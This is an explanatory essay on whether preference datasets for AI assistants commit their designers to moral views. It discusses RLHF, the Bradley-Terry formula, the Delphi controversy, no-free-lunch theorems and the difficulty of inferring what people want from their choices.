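# Whether preference data for AI assistants commits its designers to moral views

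## What is preference data, and what would make it morally committed?

Preference data are records of people choosing between answers. Developers build an AI assistant on top of a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Without further training, the model tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including insults and false claims. To steer it, developers gather prompts, obtain two or more candidate responses to each, and ask people, called annotators, which response is better. The resulting records form a preference dataset, and the people who judged the responses are its annotator pool.

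Researchers disagree about whether building a preference dataset commits its designers to moral views. Some hold that the dataset records only what the annotators think, not the designers' own ethics. Others reply that designers need some view of what is good to decide what to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. The two sides disagree about where in the process designers make choices and what it would take to defend each one.

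### From one comparison to a tuned assistant

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert describes asking two assistants in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets about dreams and hope. The other was looser, with a joke about a three-second memory and a hope of fresh flakes. A checker could mark an answer to "Who is president of the United States?" right or wrong, but the poems can only be judged by somebody's preference.

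If an annotator prefers the couplets (A) to the looser poem (B), the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two poems and the verdict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) describes how designers usually use such rows in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it calls the dominant method. Annotators rank responses by some criterion. Where several annotators have judged the same response, the designers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. They then train a reward model, which can give any response a score that predicts human approval, and use those scores to adjust the language model.

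Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that early in training poem A scores 2.0 and poem B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose A. The annotator chose A, so the training procedure slightly raises A's score and lowers B's. If the annotator had chosen B, the scores would have moved in the opposite direction by nearly three times as much, because the prediction would have been further off. Over many thousands of rows, the scores settle at the values that best reproduce the recorded choices.

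Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. The formula also leaves out the reasons behind a choice. A 73% probability of choosing A could equally describe a pool in which 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A or a single person who wavers and picks A about three times in four. Lambert remarks that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number.

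In the last step, the assistant generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If annotators liked couplets, the assistant will write more couplets, including on subjects that no annotator saw. Extending past choices to new cases requires an inductive bias, meaning assumptions beyond the data that lead a learner to generalise one way rather than another ("bias" here doesn't mean prejudice). A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

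### Where the designers choose

Every row combines a prompt, some candidate responses and a judgement, and each of these has its own source.

Prompts may come from real users, from annotators or from a list that staff wrote. If no prompt mentions assisted dying, the reward model gets no direct evidence about assisted dying, but it will still score responses on the subject when a user raises it.

The candidate responses usually come from a language model. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 research papers and found that researchers typically prompted a model to generate two responses. The designers pick that model and decide how different its two responses should be, which limits the preferences annotators can express; an annotator shown two rhyming poems, for example, cannot choose free verse.

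Coyne lists four groups of decisions that designers make about the judgements. They select the annotators and set their qualifications. They write the instructions, which name the criterion (such as helpfulness or harmlessness) and set the form of the answer. They decide how to check the work, perhaps by measuring how far annotators agree with one another or by comparing their answers with "gold" answers that the designers supplied. And they decide whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify these decisions only partly, or not at all. In some projects a second language model does the judging instead of a person, so the designers choose which model to use and how to prompt it.

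The designers also influence which features a model can learn from, and "feature" has two senses. It can mean a column that somebody recorded in a table. *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) used a corpus called Social Chemistry, which holds 292,000 rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Its makers chose twelve attributes for sorting the rules, among them legality, cultural pressure and categories of moral foundations. A feature can also be a property that varies in the text. Nobody tagged the goldfish poems for rhyme, but if the chosen poems mostly rhyme and the rejected ones mostly do not, the reward model can still learn to reward rhyme. Leaving a column out of a table therefore removes that information, unless other columns happen to carry it, but a model can still learn from an untagged property of a text as long as the texts differ in it.

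### When a choice needs a moral premise

In another prompt, a user says that a close friend has written a bad novel and wants an opinion on it. Response A advises telling the friend plainly that it is bad, and Response B advises only praising the effort. The annotator picks one and the reward model scores both, using the same calculation as in the goldfish example. But people have moral views about whether to be candid or tactful, and a dataset full of such comparisons will push the assistant towards one or the other.

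Does it follow that the designers have a moral view? That depends on what ties a view to a choice. A normative commitment, in the sense used here, is a position on what is right, good or fair that a design choice needs for its justification. (Lambert points out that "value" in reinforcement learning also names a numerical estimate of future reward, which has nothing to do with ethics, and that RLHF papers do not always keep the two apart.)

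The emphasis on justification comes from a distinction by the philosopher Zina Ward. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, applies it to the design of learning algorithms. Values can cause a choice, and a choice can affect things that people value. Sterkenburg follows Ward in treating both as trivial, because somebody's values lie behind every decision to start a project, and any system that people use has effects they care about. Values can also motivate a person's choice, or be among the reasons that would justify it, whatever the motive was. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes to expand health benefits for the elderly because the change will make him money. Profit is his motivating reason. In public he may cite inequalities in healthcare, which is a justifying reason and could be a good one.

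Suppose a firm hires annotators in one country because they cost less, but defends the decision by saying that they resemble its customers. That defence works only if an assistant ought to suit its customers rather than everyone its answers affect. This is a normative commitment, even if nobody at the firm has thought about it. The firm could instead defend the decision by cost alone, but then it would have no answer for anyone who asked whether the decision was fair.

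Sterkenburg notes that Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of science, rejects psychological accounts like Ward's and treats the role of values as a matter of logic. Winsberg's objection seems strongest against claims about motives, and much weaker against asking which premises a defence requires.

Some choices about preference data require stronger moral premises than others. Designers who delete duplicate rows can defend that on grounds of accuracy, without any moral premise. Designers who tell annotators to reject any response that helps a poisoner need a moral premise, but one that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a follower of almost any religion could all provide. Designers who tell annotators to prefer the honest response even when it hurts have to rank honesty above kindness, at least for cases like the novel, and many thoughtful people would refuse to do that.

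These cases show the difference between two claims that are easily confused. The weak claim is that building a preference dataset always involves some value judgement, in the sense that any complete justification of the dataset needs a premise about what is right, good or fair. If "involves" meant only that values were among the causes, the claim would be trivial, because that is true of every dataset and every bridge. The strong claim is that building the dataset commits its designers to a particular moral view, such as a theory or a ranking of values. The rule about poisoners supports the weak claim but not the strong one. Evidence for the strong claim has to show that the designers needed that particular view to justify the dataset and that rival views would not have been enough.

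### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released an online demonstration of Delphi, a system that Jiang and co-workers had trained to predict people's moral judgements. Given "helping a friend", Delphi returned "it's good"; given "helping a friend spread fake news", it returned "it's bad". The training data were 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, compiled from existing datasets. Most concern a single situation and only about 28,000 compare two, so Delphi is related to preference-tuned assistants but is not one. It is relevant here because its builders argued at length that learning from examples keeps the designers' ethics out.

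Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and that visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the site added a disclaimer, and soon after that it required visitors to accept a set of terms.

The first version of the *Delphi* paper presented the work as descriptive ethics: it would capture what people judge and make no claim about moral truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply by Zeerak Talat and co-authors, rejects that description. It argues that surveying people's judgements is descriptive, but Delphi returns new verdicts on situations nobody has judged. Because a moral verdict prescribes how things ought to be, anyone who builds a system to issue such verdicts has built a normative system, even if they call it descriptive. Conflicting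 opinions, which a survey should welcome, then become a problem because a system that guides conduct should not contradict itself.

In their reply, the critics also object to using the crowd's average as a standard. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean guess was very close to the true figure. The critics argue that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no independently checkable answer, and that the majority can be plainly wrong. They cite hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

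The argument concerns what people do with the judgements more than the judgements themselves. A psychologist could treat the same 1.7 million verdicts as an ordinary survey. The designers of an assistant cannot treat preference data this way, because they collect comparisons so that the assistant will produce more of what annotators chose, and they need some reason to think it should. So the critics have a good case for the weak claim, but much less of a case for the strong claim, because showing that an output is normative does not show which norms its builders had to accept.

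When Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in 2022, they gave it a philosophical foundation based on a procedure for ethics that John Rawls had proposed in 1951. The procedure is to put many cases to many people, look for patterns in their judgements, and state the patterns as general principles. Jiang and colleagues wrote that following Rawls lets them "avoid taking a side on philosophical debates about the nature of morality". The method may converge on objective moral truths if there are any, much as science refines ordinary perception. If morality is a human construction, the method still yields a representative picture of what many people share.

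This is a fair defence of neutrality about whether moral truths exist, but the critics had complained about verdicts on what to do. On that point, the revised paper argues that society has reached no consensus on moral principles, and that scientists who programmed principles in would be imposing their own. Yet it also describes adding a corpus about social bias to the training data to reduce racism and sexism, and accepts that equity goals can guide which examples are selected. Most readers will approve of this choice of data, but nobody could defend it without a moral premise.

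A year before Delphi appeared, Gabriel (2020) described the underlying difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. If a machine infers values from human behaviour or opinion, nobody has to write principles down, but Gabriel finds that moral questions remain. Someone must still decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to include people who are manifestly unethical or fanatical. Collecting more data cannot resolve these questions, because facts about what people do or believe do not settle what anyone ought to do, and the people in the data could be mistaken.

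That argument is persuasive, but it shows only that a designer needs at least one premise of the form "the assistant ought to follow these people's judgements". A designer can accept that premise without taking a side between honesty and kindness. Gabriel also suggests, cautiously, that systems trained by reinforcement learning may be easier to align with consequentialist theories than with theories built on rights, because maximising a reward resembles the utilitarian aim of maximising happiness. If so, that would support the strong claim. But the resemblance is one of form, since a reward model trained on ratings from annotators who penalise every broken promise will give high scores to promise-keeping, whatever its consequences.

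The two sides have since moved closer. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) claim only that learning from examples lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments". They grant that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they inevitably made some value-laden choices. They also describe the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American, which supports a doubt *A Word on Machine Ethics* had raised about the data's diversity.

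The 2025 paper gives an example of such a choice. The team tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that paired 213 social identities with rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases. Extra training data on social justice reduced this to 0.7%. The team had to assume that people of every identity should have every right in the Declaration to count these cases as errors. This moral position is specific, openly stated and very widely shared.

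These builders, at least, have more or less conceded the weak claim, so the argument has shifted to how much the designers decide and what entitles them to rely on annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different defence of the dataset, and Coyne finds that researchers mix the roles in published work, generally without saying so. Evaluation methods have changed less. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that tests still focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements on curated scenarios.

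### What alignment papers mean by "values"

If designers always stated the values they had in mind, their commitments would be easy to identify. Smart and colleagues checked how often designers do this in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They started from four influential papers on training with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central topic. Two team members then read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

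| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe "values" | 79% |
| Treat preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Treat principles as the basis of values | 9% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Do not say which group's values to follow | 91% |
| Use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% |

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 articles, also treats the vocabulary as unsettled and proposes a more precise definition of "value alignment."

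The 82% figure from Smart and colleagues should not be taken to describe alignment research as a whole. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, so a sample of papers citing them was likely to be heavy on preferences. The readers also disagreed a good deal. The paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, two readers agreed 75% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.22. This measure corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement chance would produce. The answers on preferences and principles are somewhat firmer, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. It seems safe to conclude that most of these papers leave "values" undefined, but not to rely on the exact percentage.

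Smart and co-workers draw a stronger conclusion from their counts. They argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation must believe, at a minimum, that human values are individual, rational, static, abstract and reducible to a single quantity that people maximise. They build on a critique by Zhi-Xuan and others of the "preferentist" view that preferences adequately represent values and that rationality consists in satisfying preferences. If this conclusion held, it would come close to the strong claim. But an engineer needs no theory of value to use the Bradley-Terry formula because it predicts annotators' choices well, just as a pollster can put a single number on a voter's mood without believing that moods are numbers. The engineer would need a further justification to call the tuned assistant "aligned with human values", since good prediction of some annotators' choices does not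 support that description.

Authors in the sample differ on this point. Leike and others (2018) claim that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. Ouyang and others at OpenAI (2022), whose paper is one of the four starting points, are more careful. They say their procedure aligned the model GPT-3 with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not with any broader notion of human values. That claim goes no further than the data support, but a designer who makes it would still need a reason for letting that group shape an assistant for the general public.

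## What must any learner assume before it can generalise?

The judgements in a preference dataset cannot by themselves determine how a reward model scores new responses, because many scoring rules can fit every judgement and still score other responses differently. Computer scientists encountered this problem long before AI assistants existed. In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined what is now called inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). The term applies to any learner, meaning any procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new cases.

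### Eight kinds of request

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines, and its designers describe each request by three yes/no features: whether it asks about a dangerous dose, whether the user claims to be a clinician, and whether it names a particular person. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of request. A rule assigns "permit" or "refuse" to each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) do the same arithmetic in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* with bowls of oatmeal, which are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not.

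Suppose annotators now label five of the eight kinds correctly. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels cut 256 rules to 8. Those 8 rules agree about the five labelled kinds and cover every possible way of labelling the other three. Four of them allow answering a clinician's question about a dangerous dose and four forbid it. The rules also split 4 to 4 on each of the other two unlabelled kinds.

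More labels do not break the tie. A sixth label would leave four rules, split 2 to 2 on each of the two remaining kinds of request, and a seventh would leave two rules that disagree about the last kind. Without some further assumption, a label on one kind of request carries no information about any other, so annotators can complete the table only by labelling every kind. They could do that for eight kinds, but thirty yes/no features would give more than a billion.

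The designers can break the tie by restricting the rules that the learner can output. The set of allowed rules is called its hypothesis class. One such class contains only rules that depend on a single feature or on none. It has eight members: always permit, always refuse, and two rules for each feature. Of these, only "refuse if the request asks about a dangerous dose" fits the five labels. Another class contains the rules that refuse exactly when two chosen features take particular values. Of its twelve members, only "refuse if the request asks about a dangerous dose and the user does not claim to be a clinician" fits the labels.

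| Dangerous dose? | Claims to be a clinician? | Names a person? | Annotators' label | Single-feature rule | Two-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| No | No | Yes | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| No | Yes | No | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Permit | Permit |
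| Yes | Yes | No | None | Refuse | Permit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Refuse | Permit |

Both rules match the annotators' judgments perfectly, but they give opposite results for clinicians who ask about dangerous doses. The difference comes entirely from the hypothesis class, so whoever chose the class decided whether those clinicians get an answer, quite possibly without thinking about them.

A restriction can also exclude the right rule. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a learner with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe, and therefore to learn, the concept it needs. If the annotators do exempt clinicians, a learner limited to single features cannot find their rule, even with all eight kinds labelled. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed letting the program extend its own language, but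 it would still need some basis for choosing which extension to try.

A learner can have an inductive bias without excluding any rules. It could keep all 256 and return the shortest one that fits the labels, or it could start by giving some rules a higher probability than others. In both cases, the choice among the rules that fit the labels depends on something other than the labels.

### No learner succeeds at every task

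It might seem that a cleverer learner could do without assumptions by letting the examples show what kind of rule to expect. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove that this cannot work in general. Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns yes/no classification. Take any learner A, any set X of possible cases, and any sample size m smaller than half the number of cases in X. Then there is a task, meaning a probability distribution over labelled cases, for which both of these hold:

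1. Some rule labels every case correctly.
2. With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the m examples, the rule that A returns has an error of at least 1/8.

Error here means the probability of mislabelling a new case from the same distribution. The task can be solved, since a perfect rule exists and a learner whose hypothesis class contained only that rule would succeed immediately. Learner A fails because its inductive bias does not suit the task.

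Preference data fit this framework. A case is a prompt with two candidate responses, and the label records which response the annotator chose. No dataset covers anywhere near half of the possible prompts and responses, so preference data easily meet the condition on sample size.

The proof extends the tie in the medicines example. Suppose there are 2m cases, each equally likely to come up. A sample of m draws leaves at least half of them unseen. For any unseen case, the possible labellings of all 2m cases form pairs that differ only on that case. The learner receives identical examples under both labellings in a pair, so it returns the same rule, which mislabels the unseen case under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen cases. Those make up at least half of the total, so the average error is at least 1/4, and at least one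 labelling must give an error of 1/4 or more.

The constants 1/7 and 1/8 come from turning this average into a probability. Suppose the error is at least 1/8 in a fraction p of samples. The error cannot exceed 1, so the average error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

These constants make the theorem look weaker than it is. If there are at least k times as many possible cases as examples, the average error of 1/4 rises to 1/2 − 1/(2k). With a hundred times as many, the error is 0.495, barely better than tossing a coin. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check every step.

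### Averaging over every possible problem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved an older and more famous version. If one averages uniformly over all possible problems, every learner has the same expected error, exactly 1/2, on cases outside its sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount that Wolpert took this to mean that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Researchers often choose between learners by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the most accurate. On Wolpert's reading, they would have as much formal justification for keeping the least accurate.

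*Understanding Machine Learning* also averages over labellings in its proof, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. Wolpert's conclusion is about the average itself, so it depends on how the labellings are weighted. In the medicines example, a uniform average gives each of the 256 rules the same weight. After five labels, the 8 remaining rules still have equal weight, so the chance that annotators would refuse a clinician who asks about a dangerous dose is 4 in 8, whatever the five labels were.

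Different weights give a different answer. Suppose the rule "refuse if the request asks about a dangerous dose" starts with nine times the weight of any other rule. It then has 9 of the 16 units of weight among the surviving rules. Three other surviving rules also refuse the clinician, so refusal has 12 of the 16 units, or 75%. The labels are now informative because they eliminated many rules that would have permitted dangerous requests and did not eliminate the heavily weighted rule.

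A uniform average therefore amounts to assuming that labelled cases teach nothing about unlabelled ones, so all learners do equally badly under it. Rao and others made this criticism in 1995, describing the assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, and that, of all possible weightings, as many favour one learner as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the uniform average from problems to weightings of problems, where it needs justification just as much. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the universe generating learning problems with fixed chances. Their case seems right, and it matters for the argument about preference data. The version with no average shows that each learner does badly on some tasks that another learner could handle.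 Someone who relied on Wolpert's version might go further and conclude that any assumption about unseen cases is as good as any other, so that only the designers' tastes could explain their choice.

### What a restricted hypothesis class guarantees

Learning theory also has good news. Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite, and the learner returns whichever rule in H makes the fewest errors on the examples, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. Suppose too that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the learner will meet later. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that a sample of the following size is then enough:

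m ≥ 2 ln(2|H| / δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules in the class H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tolerance ε is how far the returned rule's error may exceed that of the best rule in H, and δ is the acceptable probability that a misleading sample makes the guarantee fail. The formula holds for every distribution of cases, so the designers need not know which kinds of request are common.

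With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives 1,154 examples for the eight single-feature rules in the medicines example and 1,847 for all 256 rules. The larger class has 32 times as many rules but needs only 60% more examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. The tolerance, ε, has a greater effect, because halving it quadruples the number of examples needed.

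With thirty features, 62 rules depend on one feature or none, and 1,564 examples are enough for the guarantee to hold for that class. For the class of every possible rule, the formula gives about 149 billion examples, roughly 139 times the number of possible cases. That figure is an upper limit, so fewer might do. The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because, without a restriction on the class, it holds only once the sample is so large that the learner has seen practically every case and no longer has to generalise.

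The guarantee is also relative to the class. *Understanding Machine Learning* divides a learner's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best rule in the class, and estimation error is the returned rule's additional error. Suppose annotators refuse dangerous questions except from clinicians, and all eight kinds of request are equally common. Then every single-feature rule gets at least two kinds wrong, so the approximation error is at least 25%. More examples from the same annotators, or from a thousand others who follow the same rule, would reduce only the estimation error.

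Designers who enlarge the class to reduce approximation error generally raise the estimation error, because more rules can then fit a small sample by luck. They need a class that probably contains a good rule and is small enough to search with the data they have. The formula helps them choose the size of the class, but they need some knowledge or belief about the task to choose which rules to put in it.

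The guarantee also assumes that the training prompts and later requests come from the same distribution. Requests from the public may differ in wording and purpose from the prompts that annotators saw, and the guarantee does not cover such a shift. Sterkenburg notes that theorists adopt the assumption partly for mathematical convenience, and that it is implausible for some real problems.

### General rules and specific models

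If every learner fails at some task, what justifies using one learner and not another? Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer by distinguishing a learning rule from the combination of a learning rule and a model, since the word "algorithm" is often used for both. A learning rule is a general procedure, such as "return the rule in H with the fewest errors". It needs both data and a model, which here means the hypothesis class H (a narrower use of "model" than in "language model"). Once somebody supplies H, the combination maps data to conclusions, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it.

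The two parts call for different justifications. The learning rule can be justified for any problem of its type, because the guarantee in the previous section holds whatever H contains, as long as H is not too large. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show the value of this guarantee by comparing the learning rule with a perverse procedure that returns the rule in H with the *most* errors on the examples. By the same mathematics, that procedure comes close to the worst rule in H as the sample grows. So a designer has a good reason to minimise errors, whether the problem concerns oatmeal or medicines.

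The model has no such all-purpose defence. A designer who chooses single-feature rules needs some reason to think that one of them will do well on this problem. Experience with similar cases might supply a reason, but relying on it requires further assumptions, which need justifying in turn, with no obvious end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that machine learning inherits David Hume's problem of how past observations can support conclusions about unobserved cases.

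Bayesian learning divides in the same way, into Bayes's rule, which is used to revise probabilities when evidence arrives, and a prior, which is the set of probabilities the learner must start with before any evidence. Giving one medicines rule nine times the weight of the others was a choice of prior. Somebody has to choose, since even a uniform prior over the 256 rules is a choice, and a poor one for learning.

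The boundary between method and model is harder to draw for neural networks. Sterkenburg uses an early example, a 1989 network that read handwritten digits from US postcodes. The arrangement of its units and connections determined which classifiers it could express, much as a hypothesis class does, and the training procedure searched among them for one with few errors. Today's networks are far larger, and by classical theory they should generalise badly because their hypothesis classes are so rich. Yet they often generalise very well, and Sterkenburg writes that theorists do not yet understand why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also call the separation of method and model contentious for deep learning.

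Reward models are networks of this kind. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to them, as it does to any procedure that turns examples into a rule. Their inductive bias depends on the network's design, on what the underlying language model learned from its text, and on training details that engineers may have chosen for speed, but nobody wrote it down as a list of permitted rules. The designers of a reward model have therefore made assumptions about unseen cases that they may not be able to state.

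### Telling wants from mistakes

Designers who want an assistant to serve people's preferences face a problem beyond predicting labels, because a choice reflects both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. An annotator may choose the worse response through haste or misunderstanding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone could separate these two influences.

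Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three mathematical objects. The policy is what the agent does in each situation. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and tries to work out the planner and reward function that produced it. They make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation couldn't help.

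A learner cannot infer the reward function from the policy alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

Less peculiar planners cause trouble too. Recall the user who wanted an opinion on a friend's bad novel, and suppose an annotator always prefers the candid response to the tactful one. Three explanations fit equally well:

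| Annotator | Value of candour | Value of tact | How the annotator chooses | What would serve the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Candour |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Tact |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks candour regardless | Either |

The anti-rational annotator hates candour and always picks what he hates. He makes the same choices in every situation as the rational annotator, who likes candour and picks what he likes, because reversing both the values and the method of choosing cancels out. But an assistant trying to serve him would have to do the opposite of what would serve the rational annotator. Using a theorem by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does, some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half of the worst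 possible loss.

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational annotator as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does little to rule it out. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is how researchers usually escape no-free-lunch results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Adding two minus signs to a program for the true planner and reward function produces the reversed pair, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Similarly, a program for the policy needs only a few extra symbols to become the fully rational explanation in the table, or the indifferent one. Any explanation of the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so these crude explanations are close to the shortest possible.

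Both results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but that would hide the assumption in the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible explanation, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, to be appreciably longer than the crude ones. They conjecture that it is, and their support is mostly qualitative. Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even the same person can give different answers when asked twice. And nobody has found a simple method for inferring what people want from their behaviour, despite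 a very long search.

A published objection to this conjecture is that, even if the sensible explanation is long, the shortest program for human behaviour may well be long too, because the behaviour is also complicated. That program might even work by representing what people want and how they go wrong. If so, the crude explanations would have to contain it plus a few extra symbols, and Occam's razor would favour the sensible explanation. The other part of the objection is that the original argument would also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could always propose an empty starting state and a "law" that simply lists everything that happens.

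Armstrong answers that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could complete the task, but someone who could predict every human choice would still have to decide which choices were mistakes. For example, paying more for chocolate because it tastes better isn't a mistake and paying more because of one's social security number is, but a forecast of what people will pay does not contain that distinction.

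The objection does expose a gap, because the length of the sensible explanation matters only in comparison with the shortest program for the behaviour, and nobody knows what that program looks like. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A defender of simplicity can say that its two extra minus signs still add length, but so small a difference could vanish or change direction in another programming language, which makes it a weak basis for deciding whether people love candour or hate it.

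A modest assumption such as "people usually choose what they want more often than what they want less" excludes the anti-rational annotator, though not every subtler error. Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, because people produce a great deal of data that a system could use once it had the basics right, but it may need more than some optimists expect. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which suggests that people already share the necessary assumptions.

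Reward models contain an assumption of this kind. Treating the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula as what an annotator wants assumes that the annotator is rational apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this assumption fails when people err systematically. If tired annotators always choose the longer response without reading either, a reward model will correctly predict their choices, but designers who read its scores as wants will conclude that people want longer responses.

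### What kind of assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises "normative assumptions", and compare their result with Hume's thesis that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The assumptions are normative in the sense that calling a choice a mistake applies a standard of rationality, but that standard need not be a moral one. For example, someone can believe that an annotator misjudged which response she would prefer on reflection without believing that candour is better than tact.

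The no-free-lunch theorem is even further from ethics. Its labels are zeros and ones, which could represent whether oatmeal tastes good as easily as whether a request is permitted. The theorem shows that anyone who generalises from some cases to others relies on an assumption that the labels do not supply. As Sterkenburg observes, people can adopt such assumptions simply because they believe them. For example, a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt forms a particular crystal may infer that all samples do. This inference needs the assumption that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, which is a claim about crystals rather than a moral view.

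Philosophers such as Johnson and Dotan argue that values enter nonetheless, but their argument needs premises beyond the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem requires a designer to assume something, but the assumption need not be moral. One designer might choose the hypothesis class that exempts clinicians because she expects annotators to exempt them, a prediction she could test with two more labels. Another might choose it because he thinks an assistant ought to trust people who say they are clinicians, whatever the annotators would say.

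## Is an inductive assumption a moral commitment?

A designer who exempts clinicians from a refusal rule because she expects annotators to exempt them has made an assumption about annotators, which may be true or false. Johnson (2024) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values still enter learning programs, and that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could not keep them out. But in a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought that algorithmic decisions could be free of human bias.

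### From underdetermination to values

The argument starts from what philosophers call underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of data is compatible with several conclusions. It has four premises:

1. Data about observed cases never settle on their own what to conclude about unobserved cases.
2. Anyone who draws such a conclusion therefore needs further criteria for choosing among the candidates.
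3. A value-free program would have to use only epistemic criteria, meaning criteria that help people find out what is true.
4. Nobody can cleanly separate epistemic criteria from social and moral values.

Johnson concludes that programs which learn from real-world data and affect people's lives cannot be value-free.

The medicines example illustrates the first two premises. Five labels were consistent with eight rules, and the designers needed a further assumption to choose among them. Few people on either side dispute this. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, also denies that a program can learn from data alone, but describes what else it needs as conceptual or theoretical resources. A theory of how annotators judge requests would be one such resource, and a theory is not obviously a value, so the argument depends on the fourth premise.

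Johnson defends that premise in two ways, both adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino. The usual list of epistemic criteria comes from Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. In the 1990s Longino compared Kuhn's list with one from feminist work on science that included novelty and applicability to human needs.

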